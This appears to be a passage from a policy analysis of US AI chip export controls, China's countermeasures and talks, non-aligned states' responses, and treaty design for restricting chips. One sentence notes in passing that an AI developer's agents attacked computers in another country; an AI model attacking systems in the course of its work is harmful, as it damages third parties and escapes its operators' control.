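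The formula therefore guarantees the United States at least two of every three such chips sold in the two countries. Safety testing or inspection in China would not change that ratio, which fits the containment reading. But an official who wanted the largest possible lead would have set the Chinese share at zero. The rule looks like a partial return to the old sliding scale, in which the United States stays comfortably ahead and makes money from the difference.

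Bargaining sets a better precedent for a treaty than containment does, because it shows that Washington will lift restrictions in return for something. But it has lifted them for trade concessions, and Beijing has not yet seen them lifted for compliance with an AI rule. Chatham House criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a geopolitical prize to restrict or trade away, and calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". A state outside the treaty could conclude that it should hold out for a private deal, and states that had already joined might worry that Washington would trade exemptions for concessions from those that hadn't.

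### Can a lead be a safety measure?

Many supporters of the chip controls believe that an American lead makes the world safer. They argue that a country must be well ahead to spend six extra months on testing without falling behind its rival. They also care who first builds an AI that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". On this view, a democracy is less likely to abuse such power because voters, courts and the press can restrain its government.

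This is a serious argument, and people can make it without wanting to keep China poor. But the same belief in a decisive advantage gives China a strong reason to race. Triolo describes American officials as expecting that the winner could force the loser to submit in five to ten years, and perhaps even change its regime. A government that thought its rival was planning for this would be unlikely to agree to stay behind, whatever it thought of the rival's courts and press.

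It is also unclear whether the United States would use its lead for safety. Trump cited the lead as a reason not to add guardrails. A supporter could answer that the lead is too small to risk, since The Korea Times notes that Chinese models are by some measures already as capable as American ones. If that is right, nobody has yet seen what Washington would do with a comfortable lead. But if officials think the lead should always be as large as possible, they may never consider it large enough to use for safety.

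Whether the US can pursue AI dominance and also support a treaty open to China on equal terms depends on why it wants to lead. Some people want the lead as insurance while there is no agreement, or as a way to get a better one. They could give it up once inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to the same limits, so they could support trade restrictions that ended when China joined. Others think China's present government should never have the most advanced AI. They cannot offer it equal terms, because obeying an AI treaty would not change how China is governed.

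The United States could keep some advantages under equal limits. If both countries stopped at the same cap on training, China could catch up to the cap, and the American lead in the most capable models would disappear. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company could close the gap in about six months. But a cap on the size of a training run doesn't limit how many copies of a trained model a country can run. The United States could follow the same rule as China and still keep more chips and data centres, and with them a large economic lead. American officials could, with some justification, call that leadership. China might accept it, or might insist on counting each side's chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union once counted missiles.

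## What China did under chip controls

Chinese officials have denounced American chip controls for years, but denunciations are easy to make. China's actions since October 2022 are better evidence of how it would treat an AI treaty that denied it chips. It has worked to replace American technology, answered some American restrictions with its own, and kept negotiating with Washington, most recently about AI.

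### Open models and scarce chips

Chinese AI companies first made the most of the chips they could still buy. For its V3 and R1 models, DeepSeek relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first American limits. Many companies also released open-weight models, including more than 100 in 2024 from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family alone. A business that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a foreign company that might cut it off.

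*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether American policy contributed to that rise, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of other people's projects to work on them, in the weeks around four American decisions. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among programmers whom the researchers counted as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they counted as American. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited access to computing power. After October 2022, Chinese research output also grew relative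 to American output in fields that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their measurements are rough. They could not see where programmers lived, so they used the time of day and counted activity during 18 of every 24 hours as Chinese, which must include many people in other countries. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and excitement about the model could explain some of the copying. The research figures are numbers of contributions, not shares of each country's output, so they would rise with any general growth in Chinese AI research. The study makes it plausible that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but it can't show how large the effect was.

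### What the controls added

China would have done some of this without the controls. The Chinese government was encouraging open and collaborative innovation by 2015, and its 2016 five-year plan for science made technological self-reliance a national priority. Any estimate of the controls' effect has to subtract the effect of these older policies.

State spending allows a rough estimate of how much the controls added to China's investment in chips. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion. One might attribute the other 44 billion yuan, roughly $6 billion or 13 percent of the third round, to the controls. This estimate could easily be too low. The United States had already restricted sales to the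 Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the 2019 round, so the earlier growth may itself have been partly a reaction to American pressure. The fund is also only part of what China spends on chips.

The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers more by sending them customers. Subsidies can pay for a factory, but AI companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to choose weaker domestic ones. On 17 November 2026, the day after the new American rule on remote access, shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 percent, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China's industrial policy had not changed overnight, so the rule probably caused these moves. Investors seem to have expected it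 to hurt Chinese AI companies and benefit the chipmakers who would supply them instead.

China's effort to replace foreign chips with its own is weak evidence that Beijing sees the controls as containment, since even a moderate fear of being cut off would justify it. The effort matters more for China's incentive to join a treaty, because China has less to regain by joining once it makes good chips at home. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks China's priority is to stop depending on the United States within two to three years. If it managed that, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would offer China access to chips it no longer needed.

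China still relies on foreign computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Chinese companies evidently wanted foreign computing power enough to rent it overseas or break the law to get it. The new rule still lets them rent capacity in American data centres, where Washington can monitor it.

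### Chips that China turned down

Beijing has sometimes discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The Trump administration had recently allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume.

Something similar may have happened with the H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in 2026. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" from China as it tries to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Global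 Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Neither remark proves that Beijing ordered companies not to buy, since the American tariff on the H200 and the limits on licences would also have put buyers off. Bessent also had an interest in playing down the effect of US policy.

Beijing could have had several reasons for refusing. One contributor to ChinaFile thought it was pressing Nvidia to gain leverage over its head, Jensen Huang, who had influence with Trump, in the hope of getting a better chip than the one it refused. It may also have wanted to keep customers for Huawei, or to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. In July 2025 the same regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in the H20, after American politicians proposed that exported chips should report their location. That suspicion would complicate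 a treaty, since Belfield's proposal involves chips that can confirm their location.

China's conduct suggests that its companies want the chips a trade bar would withhold, but that its government would give up some good chips now to avoid depending on them later. If so, restored access would be a weaker inducement to join a treaty than the companies' demand implies. China's refusals of the H20 and H200 are only a partial test of this, because both chips were well behind Nvidia's best and came with licences that Washington could withdraw. Nobody has offered China the best chips under a binding commitment to keep supplying them.

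### Minerals for chips

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Manufacturers use these materials in products from semiconductors to military equipment, so China can restrict supplies to American companies, much as Washington restricts chip sales to Chinese ones. The table lists Chinese measures alongside the American ones that preceded or accompanied them.

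| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controlled high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and tightened checks on graphite |
| April 2025 | Announced worldwide tariffs | Controlled exports of seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extended its blacklists through the affiliates rule | Broadened its rare-earth controls |
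| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule | Suspended the ban on mineral sales to the US and the newest rare-earth controls |
| August 2026 | Had been restricting Chinese telecoms and other equipment | Banned dealings with six US entities and tightened drone exports to the US |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to advanced chips | Threatened countermeasures, then extended the suspension of the mineral ban |

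Only some of these measures were responses to chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says that observers widely saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, while the April 2025 rare-earth controls followed Trump's tariffs. The August 2026 measures responded to restrictions by the US telecoms regulator. In China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry calls them "overall restrained" and says they reflect its wish to keep economic relations stable.

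The suspensions of November 2025 were part of a truce that Trump and Xi had reached the month before in Busan, South Korea. Reports give different end dates for the truce because China suspended two sets of controls. The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The pause on additional rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, together with the tariff truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, and exporters of the minerals still need licences.

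The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying the minerals. A government certain it was being contained might still make such a deal, but only for temporary relief. This deal fits that description fairly well, since China has renewed its part for two months at a time and, according to Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, retains "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American step on chips goes further. Even in this simple exchange, American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than they expected.

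The bargain also taught Beijing that pressure works. Chinese export controls helped to make Washington back down in 2025, and one contributor to ChinaFile wrote that September that the fear of losing rare earths was making the Trump administration less willing to expand its chip controls. China obtained this relief without accepting any limit on its AI. If a treaty denied it chips, it might therefore try withholding minerals from the members before it considered joining. Barrett and Dannenberg's objection to Nordhaus, that outsiders will retaliate, matters in practice here because the members' own chipmakers need gallium. The members could reduce China's leverage by finding other sources, and China could reduce theirs by making better chips.

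### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It would also allow China to restrict exports of models that have certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The list also includes some designs for AI processors and memory chips. On 1 December, CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reported that China would probably soon finalise restrictions on some AI and biotech exports.

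The Commerce Ministry's stated reasons were security, preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". A treaty's founders could justify their own trade bar in almost the same words. The ministry may also have had commercial or strategic motives, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia saw the draft as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. Whatever its motives, the ministry accepts in the draft that a government may withhold powerful AI from foreigners because it is dangerous. This is in tension with China's praise for openness. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the 2-trillion threshold and is one of the models that Jin and colleagues cite as evidence of the rise of open Chinese AI. It is unclear how China would control exports of a model that anyone can download.

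Six weeks later, on 30 November, China announced that exports of some legged robots and related software would need licences from 29 December. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry says that such robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that controlling them follows "common international practice" and serves non-proliferation. The thresholds are technical, so a legged robot that can move at 20 kilometres an hour, for example, may need a licence wherever the buyer is.

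The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls China's robot controls tit-for-tat for the restrictions the United States placed on foreign robots in July. But the Chinese rule covers all destinations, and it hurts Chinese companies. Unitree, a robot maker that earns 40 percent of its revenue abroad, lost 8 percent of its market value the next day. Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, so China is controlling a technology in which it leads, much as the United States does with chips.

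China thus objects to how Washington uses export controls, not to export controls themselves. This removes one possible obstacle to a jointly founded treaty. China already has the lists, licensing offices and customs procedures it would need to deny goods to outsiders, and it has accepted losses for its own companies. But it has kept full discretion over its licences. A treaty would oblige it to refuse some sales it might want to make, perhaps to friendly governments, and would give other members a say in which ones. None of these controls penalises a country for staying outside an agreement, either.

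### Talks while the controls stayed

China has broken off talks with the United States to show displeasure. It suspended climate talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to the island. It has not done the same with AI talks over chip controls. In November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened the controls for the first time, both countries joined others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI safety.

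Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, with the chip controls in force throughout. In Beijing in May, they agreed to create a Board of Trade. In September, American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue during their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

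The November rule tested this arrangement almost immediately. China condemned the rule on 17 November, and on the 18th Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. They held talks on the 19th, the day the rule took effect, according to Holland & Knight. China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

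Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control". Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, and Washington announced new chip controls 16 days later. Such understandings have evidently coexisted with chip controls for some time.

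It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place, but other talks went ahead. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports meetings on agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. On 24 November China extended its mineral suspension, although it could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. By 1 December China had apparently not carried out the countermeasures it had threatened, unless the robot controls were meant as one. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the Commerce Ministry again accused Washington that day of trying to suppress Chinese AI.

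This record contradicts the strong claim that denying a country technology ends its cooperation. It is weaker evidence that China has stopped suspecting containment. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in The Straits Times, said China needed to stop a spiral of further export controls and Trump was Xi's best option. A government that felt contained would have that reason to keep talking. Xi also wants calm abroad before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but might still act later.

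Much of this patience seems to rest on Trump personally. Trump lobbied for Huang's return as head of Nvidia, which took place on 23 November, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called that a huge victory for the Chinese. China may thus have been betting that Trump would sell it chips, rather than trusting the United States to keep a promise. A ChinaFile contributor had written in 2025 that China believes Washington will try to thwart its technological progress whoever is president. If that is right, China could cooperate with Trump and still hesitate to join a treaty that his successors would have to honour.

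A dialogue also requires very little of China. Its officials can attend, learn what American officials fear, and leave without accepting any of the limits in a treaty like MIRI's. The incident channel could be a slightly harder test of China's willingness to cooperate. If a Chinese company's AI agents attacked computers in another country, as OpenAI's did in July, Beijing would have to decide whether to tell Washington about a weakness in its own systems while the US was still blocking sales of the best chips to China.

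## How non-aligned states responded to US chip rules

Most of the states a treaty would need to attract are non-aligned. They buy American chips, trade heavily with China and try not to commit to either side. China's record is a poor guide to how states such as Malaysia and Brazil would respond to trade restrictions, because they are not competing with the United States for the lead in AI. The United States has twice written chip rules that sorted non-aligned states by how much it trusted them. It issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. Its rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, so governments have had only a few weeks to respond.

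### A rule that ranked the world

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three groups, soon known as tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states and most of Southeast Asia, but also Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

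A middle-tier country could import advanced chips equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2027. The rule expressed this cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. A middle-tier company that met American security standards could also apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

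Of all the American chip rules, this one came closest to a trade restriction with published terms for relaxing it. A trade ministry could work out what signing would require and how many chips it would bring. But signing would bring a larger quota with no promise of a place in the top tier, and Washington would decide whether a government's controls were good enough.

The ranking annoyed friendly states as well as non-aligned ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from American partners and allies. The European Commission complained publicly because the rule put many EU members in the middle tier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries such as India and Switzerland would doubt they could rely on American chips and would look to China. Microsoft had a commercial interest,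 since it had data centres to fill in those countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many middle-tier governments would have signed. Governments that did nothing were no worse off for it, which might encourage a state outside a treaty to wait and see whether the trade restrictions against it last.

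### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

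The rule also covers data centres in any foreign country that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other states under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

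These obligations fall on companies, but the rule also puts pressure on governments. *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that officials reviewing a licence for Brazil will consider how well Brazilian export controls work and how far the authorities cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. A cooperative government can therefore hope for more licences, but the rule's official summary gives no standard for taking a country off the list.

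Companies that had relied on earlier American advice may feel particularly aggrieved. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously said its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau now asserts that an existing control on chips supplied "for" Chinese companies has always covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese. It advises companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Any government that depends on an American promise of chips has reason to worry about such reinterpretations, whether or not it thinks Washington wants to contain it.

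### Four governments in Southeast Asia

The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's government responded on 16 November, the day the rule appeared, by defending the country's reputation and saying that it did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that by the next day Singapore's ministries had begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for companies there.

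Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres and similar companies. She said it did not want the country to become a hub for shipping American goods on to China. Indonesia said that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. Ang reports that Indonesian police had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an investigation requested by the FBI, and found server racks without the expected chips.

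Malaysia had the most to lose, and its ministers offered reassurance while asking for details. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani sought clarification from Washington while his ministry investigated whether companies had re-exported chips. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", referring to whatever rules the relevant country set, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to lease space or provide services to firms that Washington had blacklisted, though it disputed whether one of them was Malaysian.

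Malaysia also plans to use American categories in its own law, under which data centres would have to declare only those AI chips that are subject to US export controls. Johari's ministry did not yet know which of the data centres' customers were based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Malaysia had already tightened its requirements for exporting American AI chips, or passing them through its ports, before the November rule, so its cooperation, like Indonesia's, began before the latest threat.

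In their reported statements, none of these ministers accused Washington of containing their country or repeated Beijing's complaint that the rule interfered with China's normal trade. This is some evidence that they did not see the rule as containment, but they had strong reasons to be polite. Their companies were about to apply for licences, and the bureau would accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Chinese officials have less to lose by denouncing American controls, since China already faces the strictest of them.

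### What the analysts expect

Independent analysts talked about rivalry more readily than the governments did. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told CNA that Southeast Asian governments had tried to stay neutral by welcoming data centre investment from both the United States and China. She thought this made them look like friends of their friends' enemies. She also saw practical reasons for Washington's concern. Singapore and Malaysia have laws to control strategic exports, but Thailand has not fully implemented its framework, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws.

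Wihardja called the rule a wake-up call that could make the region more attractive to investors if governments improved their controls. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies from Singapore, expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He noted that companies in the region could still rent computing power from American cloud providers, and thought the greater damage would be to countries' ambition to host and own computing power themselves.

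The expected economic damage is modest even for Malaysia. The bank CIMB estimated that a bad case, with a six-month disruption to data centre operations and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times. The government was forecasting growth of around 5 percent for 2026. CIMB's estimate covers only a delay. A permanent refusal of chips could do much more harm, because data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysia's calm response to a delay therefore cannot show how it would react to a treaty that refused it chips altogether.

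### Brazil negotiates with both suppliers

Brazil is much further from China than the four Asian countries, and Washington does not accuse it of deliberately diverting chips. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the US included Brazil because of the rapid growth of its data centres and Huawei's cloud operations there. Brazil's government set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effects, and stressed in an official note that the rule required authorisation and was not a ban.

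Unnamed officials told the Brazilian press that the government might negotiate or contest the US chip restrictions, and that the matter had caused little alarm in the executive so far, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They thought that American control over the supply of these chips gives Washington great influence over who can buy them, which is close to Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint.

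Meanwhile Serpro, the Brazilian state company that runs many of the federal government's computer systems, was negotiating to install Huawei's Ascend AI chips in its data centres and in the government's cloud. Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reports that a Serpro executive expected a first shipment soon. The American rule did not prompt Serpro's search for more suppliers, though the rule may speed it up. Serpro had tested the Huawei chips in November 2025, a year before Washington put Brazil on the list. The company says it will keep buying from Nvidia and plans to test chips from two other manufacturers.

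Brazilian commentators complained more strongly. Antonelli, who directs a Brazilian institute, accepts in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) that the security argument is serious, since no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. But she thinks the listing signals distrust and makes Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. Her objection is about sovereignty, so it would apply almost as much to a treaty run by an American and Chinese council as to an American rule, even if nobody suspected the council of wanting to hold Brazil back.

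### India and the Emirates

India, which was in the diffusion rule's middle tier but is not on the list of November 2026, responded to the rule by continuing to buy chips and talk with the United States. In late January 2025, its government announced that companies would supply more than 18,000 AI processors for a national programme. The rule would have capped the whole country at about 50,000 H100s. In February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to prepare a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. Neither step shows that India liked the rule, but India did not turn to Chinese chips in response.

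The United Arab Emirates went further to satisfy Washington. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family, had sold Chinese investments and begun removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones. This is the clearest case of a non-aligned state giving up Chinese ties for access to American chips. Yet the November 2026 rule limits its licence exception to preapproved entities, so the Emirates' concessions won easier access only for a negotiated list of trusted buyers.

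In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use them, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. American pressure can evidently make a government more cautious about turning to China in public. It may also leave that government feeling less free than before, which would not help a treaty's founders persuade it to join later.

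### Opinion polls and overlapping clubs

Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute asks academics, officials, business people and others across Southeast Asia which side the region should take if it had to choose between the United States and China. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China, but in early 2025, 52.3 percent chose the United States. Washington published the diffusion rule while the 2025 survey was still under way, so the rule did not cause a large swing against the United States. But most respondents probably gave more thought to trade and the South China Sea than to chips, and they are a small, educated part of the population.

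When forced to choose, more than 70 percent of respondents in Malaysia and Indonesia picked China in both years. Their governments nevertheless cooperated with American investigations of chip smuggling, so favouring China evidently doesn't stop a country from obeying American rules on American chips. When asked in 2024 how the region should handle the rivalry, only about 8 percent of respondents wanted it to side with one of the two powers.

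Governments have also joined groups led by each side. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and promised to share Chinese experience and technology with developing countries. A year later it reportedly had 29 founding signatories. This does not show that American chip rules drove states towards China, since many would welcome help with AI anyway. A state giving up access to American chips in order to join would be stronger evidence.

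The United States started Pax Silica, a group meant to secure AI supply chains from minerals to finished chips, in December 2025. Singapore and Israel were among the early signatories, and the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. India and the Emirates also belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025, a few days before the diffusion rule came out, so the rule cannot have been its reason for joining.

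Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are on the November licence list even though they belong to Pax Silica. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also bars Israel's chip designers from qualifying as "authorized" designers, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption in getting advanced chips from foreign factories. Pax Silica never promised its members exemption from export controls, so Washington broke no commitment to them. But these governments have now seen that joining an American-led technology group does not protect them from American restrictions. They may therefore give less weight to the trade that a treaty promises to restore (D in the earlier worked example).

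### An exemption for American companies

The strongest objection to the November rule is that it treats buyers in the same country differently depending on who owns them. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google wants advanced chips for a data centre in São Paulo, its supplier only has to report the shipment, but a Brazilian competitor in the same city has to wait for the US government to decide on a licence. The Brazilian software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, told Exame that this could create unequal competition. It also worried about universities and research centres that need advanced computing.

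This supports a commercial reading, in which American firms benefit because their competitors must wait, rather than a containment one. A government that wanted to hold Brazil back would hardly encourage American companies to build large data centres there. Brazilian users could still rent as much computing as those companies would sell them, but the country might lose the chance to own the business. Indian officials made a very similar complaint about foreign suppliers of CFC substitutes.

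The exemption can also be explained by security, since Washington can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. The other half of the rule fits this explanation better than the commercial one. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese firms faces the same licence requirement as a Malaysian-owned one. If the drafters had wanted only to help American cloud companies, they could have let them keep these customers, who are valuable because Chinese demand helped drive Southeast Asia's data centre boom.

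How much weight the drafters gave to commerce is unclear from the evidence. The effect on a non-aligned government is the same either way, and the government may care more about the effect than the intention. The rule is meant to contain Chinese access to computing, and part of the burden falls on countries such as Malaysia because they host the computing. A Malaysian official could think that Washington has nothing against Malaysia, that its policy towards China is containment, and that American companies will profit from it. Asking only whether such a state "sees containment" would not capture all three beliefs.

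### Why compliance does not predict accession

So far, these states seem to have resented the US rules and complied with them more than they have turned to China, though they have often joined both sides. This doesn't show that they would also join a treaty, partly because their governments had very little to decide. US law applies to the companies that sell the chips, and these companies will not ship without a licence, whatever the buyer's government thinks. Amir's promise to comply with the rules of "the relevant country" was therefore mostly a promise not to obstruct a supplier's law. To join a treaty, a government must itself choose to take on the obligations, often after a vote in its legislature.

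The obligations would also be much heavier. Thailand has promised to examine data centres more closely, and Malaysia plans to make them declare certain chips. MIRI's draft would add a cap on AI training, American and Chinese inspectors, and tight limits on buying chipmaking machines. Malaysia has not yet identified all the Chinese customers of its data centres, so even a willing government might find it hard to prove it was complying.

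A government that complies with an American rule can also still pursue other options. Serpro can negotiate with Huawei while Brazil's task force talks to Washington. If China were outside the treaty, a member might have to stop supplying computing power to Chinese companies, and it would be responsible for that decision. A Malaysian minister can tell Beijing that American suppliers gave him no choice, but he could not say that about a treaty his government had chosen to join. China could retaliate against that member, and it has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, as Antonelli points out.

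However, some states that resent the American rules might find a treaty easier to accept. It could give them a vote, a published standard for regaining access and equal treatment for their companies, none of which they have now. Antonelli's complaint about permanent dependence on another government's permission would be weaker if Brazil had helped to decide the terms. The November responses therefore do not establish even a minimum number of states that would join, because a treaty would both require more of governments and offer them more than the present rules do.

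It is also too early to draw firm conclusions. At the start of December 2026, data centres with Chinese customers still had more than two months to obtain licences, and nobody knew how quickly Washington would process applications from the five countries. If it approves most of them promptly, governments may come to see the licences as ordinary paperwork. If it refuses many while American companies keep building in neighbouring countries, Brazil may contest the rule after all, and Serpro's next order from Huawei would be harder to explain as routine diversification.

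## Treaty rules that could make denial look less like containment

Drafters could include rules that a government bent on containment would find hard to accept. If the founders accepted them, a suspicious outsider might take that as evidence that containment isn't their aim, though no treaty could undo what American officials have said about dominance. Seven possible rules come from earlier treaties, the AI proposals and outsiders' complaints about American chip rules. Each would require the founders to give up some money, speed, secrecy or control.

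### Selling to outsiders that keep the limits

If restrictions depended on conduct, members would sell chips to any state that kept within the treaty's limits, whether or not it had signed. A government could then end the restrictions on it by complying, which makes containment a less likely explanation for them. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted non-members that complied with its limits.

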